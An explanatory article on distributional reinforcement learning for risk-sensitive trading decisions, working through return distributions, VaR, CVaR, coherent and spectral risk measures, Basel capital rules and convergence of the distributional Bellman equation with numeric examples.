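# Distributional reinforcement learning for risk-sensitive decisions in volatile markets

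## What distributional reinforcement learning adds to learning an average

Distributional reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that predict the whole range of outcomes an action may lead to and the probability of each. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts only the average outcome. The difference matters in financial markets, where two trades can earn the same on average while one carries a small chance of a very large loss. In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) try distributional methods on gas because of market instability, and they name the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine as recent causes.

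### An agent that trades

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by repeatedly observing a situation, acting, and receiving a number that scores the result. An agent might trade natural gas futures, which are contracts that oblige the buyer to buy and the seller to sell a set amount of gas at an agreed price on a later date. A trader who has bought futures holds a long position and gains when the price rises, while one who has sold them holds a short position and gains when it falls.

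Each morning the agent observes the state, which includes recent prices, its current position and anything else that may help (the data of Hêche and colleagues have 1,141 features for each contract and trading day). Its action is then to go long one contract, go short one, or hold nothing. The reward is the day's profit and loss (P&L), less any transaction cost. Transaction costs arise because a dealer buys at a lower price than it sells. *Gamma and Vega Hedging Using Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the midpoint of the two prices as the true value, so each trade costs half the gap.

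The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects from a given moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: the agent multiplies tomorrow's reward by γ, the next day's by γ², and so on. If three days bring rewards of 3, −1 and 2, and γ is 0.9, the return is 3 − 0.9 + 1.62 = 3.72. With γ at 1 it is 4. Cao and colleagues use 1, since their task lasts only 30 days. (In finance "return" usually means the percentage change in an asset's price, which is a different quantity.)

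The same action in the same state can lead to many price paths, so the return is random. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages over this randomness. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q is risk-neutral, meaning it maximises only the average return.

The Bellman equation ties the Q-function of one state to that of the next:

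$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}(s',a')]$$

Here π is the policy, R the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy picks there, and 𝔼 the average over everything random. Suppose a long position earns 0.5 on average today. Tomorrow the market is either calm, with probability 0.6, or turbulent, with probability 0.4. The average return from then on is 2 if the market is calm and −1 if it is turbulent. With γ at 0.9, Q is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1) = 1.22. For the best possible policy, the equation is the same except that the last term uses the highest Q available in the next state.

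This recursion lets the agent learn after each step instead of waiting until the end of the trading period. The agent compares its old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate towards that sum. Although this corrects one estimate with another, repeatedly applying the exact equation takes any starting estimate to the true Q-function exponentially fast, as Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) recall in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. In large problems a neural network holds the estimates, and Hêche and colleagues train the networks of their non-distributional agents to minimise the squared difference between the old estimate and the sum. The number with the smallest average squared difference from a set of outcomes is their mean, so a network trained this way keeps only the average of the outcomes.

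### Two trades with the same average

Consider two trades, each with ten equally likely outcomes:

- Trade A: −2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3
- Trade B: −20, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5

Trades A and B both earn 1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either. When the outcomes of each trade are ranked from worst to best, B pays more than A at nine of the ten ranks. At the remaining rank, B loses 20, which is as much as twenty such trades earn on average.

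The return distribution of an action lists its possible returns with their probabilities, so it shows this difference. To act on it, a trader needs a number that summarises the worst outcomes. One such number is value at risk (VaR), a quantile that Hêche and colleagues define, for a tail level α, as the smallest x for which the probability of an outcome of x or less is at least α. To find it, one sorts the outcomes from worst to best and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches α. VaR at 10% is −2 for A and −20 for B. At 20% it is 0 for A and 1 for B, so a trader who ranks by VaR at 20% picks B. The same holds at every level above 10%, because VaR is a single point of the distribution. If B's worst outcome were −2,000, its VaR at 20% would still be 1.

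Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, averages the outcomes in that worst share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

At α = 50%, CVaR is the average of the five worst outcomes, which is 0 for A and −2.2 for B. A smaller α means more caution. CVaR ranks A above B at every α below 100%. At 100% it equals the mean, and the two trades tie.

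| | Trade A | Trade B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| VaR at 10% | −2 | −20 |
| VaR at 20% | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR at 10% | −2 | −20 |
| CVaR at 20% | −1 | −9.5 |
| CVaR at 50% | 0 | −2.2 |

When α falls between two outcomes, CVaR includes only part of the higher one. The worst 15% of trade B consists of the −20 outcome and half of the next, so its CVaR is (0.10 × −20 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.15 = −13. A common shortcut, averaging all outcomes at or below VaR, gives −9.5. This shortcut is exact for continuous distributions but can fail for lists like these. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stress the discrete case because practical models often use scenarios and finite samples. Papers also differ in sign convention. Cao and colleagues, for instance, apply both measures to losses and minimise them, and a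 95% level on losses corresponds to α = 5% on gains.

### Options, hedges and volatility

Trade B pays off roughly like the sale of an option, a very common position in finance. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The seller collects a payment at the start and later owes whatever the option is worth. Suppose a trader sells the right to buy a share at 100, today's price, and receives 3. If the share ends at 100 or lower, the trader keeps the 3. If it ends at 120, the trader owes 20 and loses 17 overall.

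A hedge is a second position whose gains offset losses on the first. The trader could buy half a share at 100. If the share rises to 120, the half share gains 10 and cuts the loss to 7. But if the share falls to 80, the half share loses 10 and turns a profit of 3 into a loss of 7. The right amount to hold changes with the price, and Cao and colleagues note that traders must revise such hedges daily or more often. Revisions cost money, especially when the trader hedges with other options, which cost much more to trade than the underlying asset. The trader therefore makes a long series of decisions, weighing a certain cost against an uncertain loss each time. Cao and colleagues consider reinforcement learning well suited to this kind of problem, but not its usual goal of maximising the average return.

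Volatility is the size of an asset's price swings, usually measured as the standard deviation of its price changes over a period. For an option seller, large swings make large payouts more likely, and a rise in expected volatility raises the value of the option the seller owes even before the price has moved. To compare strategies with different swings, traders often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit above what a riskless investment would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of that excess profit. With a riskless rate of zero, trade A scores about 0.75 and trade B about 0.14. The ratio separates these two trades well, but the standard deviation increases with unusually large gains as well as losses, so a strategy can score poorly because of rare windfalls.

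### Randomness and ignorance

A return distribution describes how outcomes vary when an agent repeatedly takes the same action in the same state, not how well the agent knows the market. Bellemare and colleagues state that their distribution represents the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. The randomness is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in rewards, state transitions and the policy's choices, and epistemic uncertainty to a shortage of training data.

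Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a coin to illustrate the difference between a belief about an average and the distribution of outcomes. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and a long series of flips brings equal numbers of each, an observer's belief about the chance of heads narrows around 0.5. The distribution of outcomes remains half at 0 and half at 1, however long the series runs.

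Whether chance variation or model error matters more depends on who bears the outcome. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) studied a mail-order firm with 1.72 million customers. Chance variation between customers averages out over so many people, so the firm needed to worry only about errors in its estimated model. Those errors shrank with data, from 6.4% of estimated profit per customer with 0.66 million transactions to 2.9% with 16 million. A trader's P&L for the year, however, depends on a single market path, so it remains random even when the model is perfect.

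The agent's ignorance also remains, and in a market it is probably more dangerous than the randomness of returns. An agent trained only on calm years can predict a narrow return distribution for a position that a crisis would wipe out. That prediction may fit the training data perfectly, and its CVaR will make the position look safe at any α.

One way to detect such ignorance is to train several distributional agents and see where they disagree. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a decomposition that Clements and colleagues formalised. It measures randomness as the variance of the agents' averaged quantiles, and ignorance as the variance between agents at each quantile, averaged over all quantiles. Suppose one agent predicts −1 and 3, and another predicts −3 and 5. Their averaged quantiles are −2 and 4, which have a variance of 9. The agents differ by 2 at each quantile,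 which gives a variance of 1. The two parts add up to 10, the variance of all four predictions. The method has a weakness in markets, because agents that have all missed the same crisis may well agree with one another.

A single agent offers no such separation, and the spread it learns may reflect neither the market nor a sensible measure of its own ignorance. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compared learned distributions with the results of thousands of simulated continuations from the same state. One test used a purpose-built corridor game in which every step offers a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a coin flip that pays 0.5 plus or minus a visible amount. The averages are equal, as with trades A and B, and the learned distributions identified the safer action in 99 to 100% of the states where a clear difference existed. In a simplified version of the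 arcade game Breakout, Prasad found states in which the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return. The agent still predicted wide distributions there, and different ones for its two leading actions. Prasad attributes this false spread to the training process. A CVaR computed from it would look precise but would not measure any real risk.

### From variance to whole distributions

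The habit of averaging goes back to the founder of the field, Richard Bellman, who wrote in 1957 that it was fairly unanimously accepted to "use some average of the possible outcomes" as the value of a policy. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) contrasts this remark with the case for distributions. Stratton Jaquette was already studying criteria beyond the average in 1973, and *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (Sobel, 1982) gave formulas for the variance and higher moments of the return. Sobel also discussed the obstacles to using the variance formula in algorithms that maximise the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, an objective close to what many investors want.

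Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) wanted agents that could optimise financial risk measures, either VaR or expected shortfall, and objected that ordinary methods keep only the average return. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* extends Bellman's recursion from the average to the probability density of the return, and calls the result the "distributional Bellman equation". To keep the calculation manageable, they fitted one of three standard curves to the density.

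The approach became prominent in 2017, when Bellemare and colleagues allowed distributions of far more varied shape and trained them with deep neural networks. On 57 Atari games their agent averaged 701% of a human baseline, against 228% for DQN, the standard agent they had modified. The gain came from better learning rather than caution, because the agent still chose the action with the highest average. The researchers left the use of the full distribution in choosing actions to future work. The first comprehensive book on the subject, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), includes finance among its applications.

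To use the method in a market, a developer must first define the trading problem: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, and what counts as reward over what period. The developer then chooses a risk measure, which determines whether trade A or trade B is better. Only after these steps can the agent learn return distributions and use them to choose actions. Choosing actions is harder than comparing two trades, because a trading period contains many decisions and the risk that matters is usually that of the whole period. Finally, the developer tests the agent on market data that was not used in training.

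## Setting up a trading problem and choosing a measure of risk

Before any learning starts, a developer chooses the state, the permitted trades, the reward, the length of an episode and the discount factor. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a week of trading or the life of an option. These choices determine whether a CVaR of −20 is measured in euros or as an abstract score, whether it covers a week or a year, and whether it includes trading costs.

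### What the agent observes and may do

The state must include everything relevant to the agent's next decision. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, divide it into a market part and a part that records the agent's own decisions. The market part contains the prices of the instruments the agent can trade, the volatilities implied by current option prices, and the terms of any option the agent has to hedge. The other part contains the agent's position and its P&L so far. They assume that the agent's trades do not move prices, which is reasonable for a small trader but too favorable to a large one. Under this assumption, the same price path can be used to test any policy.

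Including the P&L so far in the state matters when the risk measure applies to the episode's total P&L, even though past gains do not affect future prices. Suppose the worst tenth of episodes are those that end below −5. An agent that is 10 ahead can lose 15 without ending in that tenth, while one that is 10 behind must gain at least 5 to avoid it. The two may need different trades even if prices and positions are identical. Cherrat and colleagues use the term "enlarged state" for a state that includes the P&L so far.

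Many trading agents don't use it. Hêche and colleagues' gas-trading agents observe ten days of compressed market data and their current position. In *From Risk-Neutral to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Lestia, Effendie and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that trades ten large US stocks. It observes the latest price changes, the fraction of its wealth in cash and the average number of shares it holds.

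The permitted trades limit losses even before a risk measure is applied. A gas agent may buy or sell up to three contracts a day and hold at most ten, long or short. The stock agent can only keep its current position, split all its wealth equally among the ten stocks, or sell everything.

The permitted trades also determine how a cautious agent behaves. An agent that can stay out of the market can always get a result of zero, so doing nothing scores better than any trade with a negative CVaR. When Lestia and colleagues trained agents on CVaR at 5%, a third of the runs with one algorithm and two thirds with another either lost the portfolio or settled on never trading, while no risk-neutral run did either. An option seller cannot stay out because the obligation already exists, so a more cautious seller tends to trade more.

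### Reward, discount and horizon

Cherrat and colleagues define the reward as the cash the agent receives at each date:

$$R_t = D_t - A_t H_t - c_t(A_t)$$

Here D is cash from the options the agent has bought or sold, A the number of units it buys, H their price at the midpoint between bid and offer, and c the trading cost. At the end the agent sells whatever it still holds and pays the trading cost. Suppose this cost is 1% of the amount traded. Buying half a share at 100 gives a reward of −50.5. If the agent sells at 110 the next day, it receives 54.45, and the total is 3.95, which is a gain of 5 less costs of 1.05. Some set-ups value the final position at the midpoint and charge nothing for closing it, which would give 4.5 here, so results under the two conventions are not comparable.

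These rewards add up to the P&L only if the discount factor γ is 1. With γ at 0.9, the same profitable trade has a total reward of −1.5, because the purchase counts in full and the sale at 90%. Rewarding the daily change in the value of the position avoids this problem, but late losses still count for less than early ones. Hêche and colleagues use 0.9 over episodes of five days, so a loss on the last day has 66% of the weight of one on the first. Lestia and colleagues use 0.99 over 252 trading days, which reduces that weight to 8%, so a crash near the end of the year would barely affect the CVaR. No realistic interest rate justifies such factors. For a short episode and a risk limit in money, 1 is the natural choice.

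The length of the episode changes the measured risk even when the trading strategy stays the same. Suppose a strategy's daily P&L is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its CVaR at 10% is −3.4 over five days, −7.6 over 63 days and −2.7 over 250 days. The tail loss first grows and then shrinks because the mean of the total P&L grows in proportion to the number of days, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root. Short episodes also split some losses. The gas agents trade in five-day episodes, so a loss that builds up over two weeks is divided between separate episodes. They also start each episode without a position and need four days to reach their limit of ten contracts.

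Rescaling the reward changes what CVaR measures. Hêche and colleagues divide each day's price change by the standard deviation of the ten latest changes, which keeps rewards from calm and turbulent periods at a similar size. An agent trained on these rewards learns the CVaR of a score, not of money. If the agent is long one contract, a fall of 10 euros scores −2 when the standard deviation is 5, and a fall of 2 euros scores −4 when it is 0.5, so the agent will try harder to avoid the smaller loss. Because the ten changes include the newest one, a sudden fall after nine days without any movement scores a little below −3, whether the price drops by 5 euros or by 50.

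Lestia and colleagues divide the daily change in wealth by 1,000 and then limit the result to between −1 and 1. A loss of 50,000 in one day therefore counts the same as a loss of 1,000, and applying a risk measure afterwards cannot recover the difference.

### Candidate measures

A risk measure turns the distribution of the total outcome X into one number, with larger numbers better. The oldest candidate subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

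$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

With λ at 0.1, trade A scores 0.91 and trade B scores −1.51. Like the Sharpe ratio, the formula penalizes large gains. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with a probability of 10% has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so it scores −35, lower than the score of 0 for having no ticket.

Many other measures are weighted averages of the quantiles:

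$$J_w(X) = \int_0^1 w(\tau)\,\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X)\,d\tau$$

The weight w(τ) determines how much the outcome at rank τ counts, where ranks run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. CVaR at level α puts a weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes and 0 on the rest, while VaR puts all the weight on a single rank. A mixture averages CVaR at several levels. For example, an equal mix of CVaR at 10% and 50% puts a weight of 6 on the worst tenth of outcomes, 1 on the next four tenths and 0 on the better half.

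CVaR also has a second formula, which uses a threshold b:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - X,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

The best threshold is the α-quantile. For trade B at α = 50%, that is 3, and its outcomes fall short of 3 by 2.6 on average, so CVaR is 3 − 2 × 2.6 = −2.2, as before. With the threshold b fixed, the expression is the average of a function of the outcome, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise.

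Distortions spread the weight smoothly. A distortion β(τ) is the share of the total weight that falls on the worst share τ of outcomes. Three are common:

- power: β(τ) = τᵖ, with p between 0 and 1
- dual power: β(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^q, with q above 1
- Wang transform: β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + a), with a above 0, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The dual power measure with q = 2 is the average of the worse of two independent draws. The Wang transform comes from insurance mathematics, and for a normally distributed outcome it equals the mean minus *a* standard deviations, where *a* is the transform's parameter.

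The entropic utility applies an exponential function to the outcomes themselves instead of a fixed weight to their ranks:

$$U_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big]$$

The entropic utility of X is the sure amount that an investor with exponential utility would accept in place of X. It approaches the mean as λ approaches 0 and the worst possible outcome as λ grows. For small λ, it is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. With λ at 0.1, both formulas give 0.91 for trade A. For trade B, the approximation gives −1.51, but the entropic utility is −3.28 because it also reflects that B's spread comes from one large loss.

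| Measure | Share of weight on the worst of ten outcomes | Trade A | Trade B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | – | 0.91 | −1.51 |
| VaR at 20% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Power, p = 0.75 | 18% | 0.63 | −0.96 |
| Dual power, q = 2 | 19% | 0.28 | −1.60 |
| CVaR at 50% | 20% | 0 | −2.2 |
| Wang, a = 1 | 39% | −0.34 | −6.25 |
| Half CVaR at 10%, half at 50% | 60% | −1 | −11.1 |
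| CVaR at 10% | 100% | −2 | −20 |
| Entropic utility, λ = 0.1 | – | 0.91 | −3.28 |

A scores best of any trade in the table under every measure except the mean and VaR at 20%. But not trading scores 0, which is better than A's score under the Wang transform, the mixture and CVaR at 10%. If the agent can choose not to trade, the degree of caution can therefore matter more than the type of measure.

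### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and called measures that meet them coherent. With larger scores better, they are:

- Monotonicity: a position that pays at least as much as another in every scenario scores at least as high.
- Cash invariance: adding a sure amount of money raises the score by that amount.
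- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its score, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Superadditivity: two positions together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores, so diversification never counts against a trader.

The mean minus a multiple of the variance meets only cash invariance, and the lottery ticket shows how it violates monotonicity. VaR meets every condition except superadditivity. At a level of 15%, trade B has a VaR of 1, because its large loss has a probability of only 10%. Two independent trades of type B have a 19% chance of at least one large loss, so their joint VaR is −16, far below the sum of their separate VaRs, which is 2. CVaR at 15% rewards diversification here, because it is −13 for each trade and −18.5 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −26. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures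 for Capital Determination*, point out that VaR at levels up to 50% also rewards diversification when outcomes are normally distributed. It fails to do so for positions with rare large losses, such as sold options.

A weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when its weights are never negative, average 1, and never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. Acerbi (2001) derived these conditions in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, and the measures that meet them are now called spectral risk measures. CVaR, its mixtures and all three distortions qualify, but VaR does not because it gives zero weight to every outcome worse than its chosen quantile.

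The spectral risk measures are exactly the mixtures of CVaR. One can split any weight that only steps downwards into flat blocks that all begin at the worst outcome, and a block that reaches up to rank α is a multiple of the weight of CVaR at α. Smooth weights need infinitely many blocks. Dual power with q = 2, for instance, averages CVaR over all levels between 0 and 1, with density 2α. Choosing a spectral measure therefore means choosing how much weight to give CVaR at each level. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes how Kusuoka reached the same family from a different starting point, as the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution and give no credit for combining positions that always rise and fall together.

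The entropic utility is monotone and cash-invariant but fails the other two conditions. Doubling trade B takes its score from −3.28 to −17.8, whereas positive homogeneity would require −6.56. This may not be a defect. Föllmer and Weber consider positive homogeneity questionable because it implies that an acceptable position remains acceptable at any size, and a very large position is hard to sell in a crisis. The practical drawback is that λ depends on the scale of the business, so a desk that doubles all its positions has to halve λ to keep the same attitude to risk. Lestia and colleagues also use a related coherent measure, the entropic value at risk, which replaces the fixed λ with a tail level α.

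### The price of caution in data

A common way to improve a policy is to simulate many price paths, calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the P&L on each path, and average these effects to get the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. A risk measure weights the paths in this average. CVaR at 10%, for example, multiplies the effects on the worst tenth of paths by 10 and discards the rest, so the gradient is noisy because it is estimated from few paths.

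Cherrat and colleagues show that the bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the mean squared weight on the simulated paths. CVaR at level α puts a weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α of paths and zero on the rest, so its mean squared weight is α × (1/α)², or 1/α. Each of their training steps uses 4,096 paths, which are equivalent to about 2,048 equally weighted paths under CVaR at 50% and about 410 at 10%. An equal mixture of CVaR at 1% and 10% puts a weight of 55 on the worst hundredth of paths and 5 on the next nine hundredths. Its mean squared weight is 0.01 × 55² + 0.09 × 5² = 32.5, which reduces the equivalent number of paths to about 126. In their hedging simulations, the measured variances followed nearly the same order as the mean squared weights, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98.

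A simulator can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate crash risk by generating crashes more often than they occur in reality and giving each one proportionally less weight. A developer who has only historical data cannot generate new crashes.

The mean squared weight is the same for every policy under a spectral measure, but under the entropic utility it depends on the policy's own distribution. With λ at 0.1, the mean squared weight under the entropic utility is 1.02 for trade A and 3.1 for trade B. In one simulation by Cherrat and colleagues, it was 4.5 for a seller who hedged an option in the standard way and about 440,000 for one who did not hedge. If the policy is poor at the start of training, a few paths can therefore dominate the gradient. In common price models, the entropic utility of an underhedged option seller is minus infinity, so any finite value from a simulation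 depends on how extreme the simulated paths happen to be.

A second difficulty is that the agent computes the risk measure from a learned distribution, which always contains errors. If the weights that the measure puts on the quantiles have a maximum, the error in the score is at most that maximum times the average error of the quantiles. The maximum is 1/α for CVaR and q for dual power. The power and Wang measures have no such guarantee because their weights rise without limit towards the worst outcome.

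Suppose a critic's quantiles are off by 0.01 on average, but all of the error is in the worst 1% of outcomes, which are off by 1. CVaR at 10% is then off by 0.10 and the Wang measure with a = 1 by 0.09. If the same average error is instead all in the worst millionth of outcomes, each is off by 10,000. CVaR at 10% is still off by 0.10, but the Wang measure is off by 0.87, and its error keeps growing as the quantile error is concentrated in even rarer outcomes. A few thousand training paths almost certainly include no outcome that rare, so training on them would not correct the mistake.

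This limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't mean that every estimate will fail. Cherrat and colleagues computed several risk measures from the same critic. The Wang measure was off by 9 to 10%, and CVaR at 1%, whose weight is bounded but very large, was off by about 12%. Every estimate was too optimistic.

Learning the distribution first also lets the developer calculate any spectral risk measure afterwards from the learned quantiles. A network can learn the mean directly by minimizing squared error, and individual quantiles with other loss functions, but no loss function lets it learn any other spectral measure on its own. It can learn CVaR at a given level only together with the quantile at the same level, and the developer must fix that level in advance.

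### What banks must report

Regulators require banks that calculate capital for market risk with their own models to use expected shortfall. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, requires them to compute it every day for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses such a model. Banks compute it at the 97.5th percentile of losses, which corresponds to CVaR at α = 2.5%. The basic horizon is ten days, and banks scale the figure up for risks that take longer to close or hedge. The horizon is ten days for the share prices of large companies, 20 days for energy prices and 60 days for energy price volatility.

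The rules also address the problem of calm training data. Banks must calibrate the figure to the twelve months that would have been most severe for their current portfolio, using a history that goes back at least to 2007. An agent trained on recent prices has no such correction unless its developer adds one.

An agent that maximises CVaR at 2.5% does not automatically minimise this regulatory figure. The Basel figure applies to the positions a bank holds on the day, whereas the agent's CVaR includes the trades its policy will make later. Both have to be estimated from little data. Ten years of prices contain about 250 non-overlapping ten-day periods, so the worst 2.5% consists of about six periods. The rules allow overlapping periods, but these add little independent information.

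The Basel Committee still prescribes VaR for losses from defaults, at α = 0.1% over one year, and accepts that standard backtests cannot directly validate a model at that level. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR has a statistical advantage, because errors in the far tail hardly affect it. This insensitivity is a danger for a learning agent, because the agent may drift towards trades with rare large losses, like trade B.

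The table lists the main considerations. Its last column shows how many unweighted paths would estimate the gradient as precisely as a batch of 4,096 weighted simulated paths.

| Measure | In its favour | Against it | 4,096 paths count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Coherent, cheap to learn, and can be maximised step by step | No caution | 4,096 |
| Mean minus variance | Simple and familiar to investors | Punishes gains and can reject a free lottery ticket | Depends on the policy |
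| VaR | Insensitive to errors in the far tail | Disregards the size of the worst losses and can penalise diversification | – |
| CVaR | Coherent, bounded weight, and the basis of the Basel rule | Disregards everything above its level and is costly at small α | 2,048 at 50%, 410 at 10%, 102 at 2.5% |
| Mixture of CVaR | Coherent, and covers several depths of the tail | Requires a choice of levels and shares | 126 for equal parts of 1% and 10% |
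| Dual power | Coherent, bounded weight, and takes account of all outcomes | Mild at small q, and its parameter has no direct link to a risk limit | 3,072 at q = 2 |
| Power and Wang | Coherent, and take account of all outcomes | Unbounded weight on the worst outcome | 3,641 at p = 0.75, 1,507 at a = 1 |
| Entropic utility | One parameter, and can be maximised step by step | Depends on the size of the position and can be minus infinity | Depends on the policy |

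## Learning the distribution of returns

To apply a risk measure to an action, the agent needs an estimate of that action's return distribution. With a simulator, the agent could take the action thousands of times from the same state, follow its policy to the end of each episode and record the results. Market history contains only one continuation of each day. Distributional methods therefore learn from single steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but their estimate for the next state is a whole distribution.

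### The distributional Bellman equation

The recursion behind these methods looks like the ordinary Bellman equation without the averages:

$$Z^{\pi}(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z^{\pi}(s',a')$$

Z is the random return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The right-hand side has three sources of randomness: the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on. The D above the equals sign denotes equality in distribution, meaning that both sides take the same values with the same probabilities. The two sides can still differ on any one occasion, just as two fair coins have the same distribution but show different faces half the time.

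Take the earlier example of a long position that earns 0.5 today and faces a calm market tomorrow with probability 0.6 and a turbulent one with probability 0.4. Suppose that the 0.5 is certain, that a calm market leads to a return of 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that a turbulent one leads to −4 or 2. The averages are 2 and −1, as before. With γ at 0.9, the equation gives four possible returns:

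| Market tomorrow | Return from tomorrow on | Probability | Return from today on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Calm | 3 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Turbulent | −4 | 0.2 | −3.1 |
| Turbulent | 2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The ordinary Bellman equation gives only the average return, 1.22. The distribution also includes a 20% chance of losing 3.1, so the CVaR at 20% is −3.1.

### Convergence when the policy stays fixed

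In practice the agent starts from a wrong estimate for every state and applies the equation over and over. To show that the errors shrink, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance compares them quantile by quantile:

$$W_p(X,Y) = \left(\int_0^1 \big|\mathrm{VaR}_u(X) - \mathrm{VaR}_u(Y)\big|^p\,du\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between outcomes of the same rank. Trades A and B, which each have ten outcomes averaging 1, differ by 18 at the lowest rank and by 1 to 3 at the others, so their distance is 3.6. As p goes to infinity, the distance approaches the largest gap, which is 18.

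Bellemare and colleagues proved that each update reduces the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous value, measured at the state and action where the distance is largest. Adding the same reward to two distributions leaves their distance unchanged. Multiplying both by γ shrinks it by that factor, and mixing over possible next states cannot raise it above the largest distance among those states. The true return distributions satisfy the equation exactly, so updates leave them unchanged and move all other estimates towards them. If γ is 0.9, 22 updates reduce the error to less than a tenth of its original size.

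Whether an update brings two estimates closer together depends on how distance is measured. Suppose one estimate is a sure return of 1 and the other a sure return of 2. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, an update turns them into 0.9 and 1.8, and the Wasserstein distance falls from 1 to 0.9. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, stays at its maximum because the estimates still have no outcome in common.

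Setting γ to 1 is the natural choice when the episode is short and the risk limit is stated in money, but the contraction argument then no longer shows that each update shrinks the error. A fixed horizon can guarantee convergence instead if the state includes the time left. The first exact update then gives the correct return distributions for the last day, the second gives those for the day before, and after 30 updates the distributions are correct for every day of a 30-day episode.

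Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, proves the same contraction for portfolios, where the reward depends directly on the weights the agent chooses. A second theorem covers updates that include a one-step risk measure with weight λ. Errors then shrink by the factor γ + λL, where L is the most the risk measure can change per unit of Wasserstein distance. For CVaR at 10%, L would be 10, so with γ at 0.9 the guarantee requires λ below 0.01. The guarantee therefore covers only a very small weight on risk, although the updates may well converge with larger weights.

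### Why the guarantee weakens when the policy improves

A trading agent changes its policy as its estimates change, so a small error in those estimates can become a large one. Bellemare and colleagues show this with an example that can be restated as a trade. The agent can stay out of the market and receive 0 for certain, or take a position that gains 1.01 or loses 0.99 with equal probability. The position gains 0.01 on average. If the agent's estimates of both outcomes are 0.02 too low, the position appears to lose 0.01 on average, and the agent prefers to stay out.

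The next update passes this choice back to the preceding state. The estimate there becomes a certain return of 0, while the correct distribution has outcomes of 1.01 and −0.99. The Wasserstein error rises from 0.02 to 1, even though the error in the average falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

As the policy is repeatedly improved, average returns converge exponentially fast to those of the best policy. The return distributions are only guaranteed to approach the set of distributions that sequences of optimal policies can produce, and they may alternate forever if two actions tie. A fixed tie-breaking rule makes them converge to a single limit. Markets probably produce many near-ties because most positions have an average profit close to zero, so the CVaR of a state can swing during training even after its average has settled.

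These results concern agents that choose the action with the highest average return. "Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning" (2018), which introduced IQN, one of the algorithms below, listed as an open question whether similar guarantees hold for agents that choose by a risk measure.

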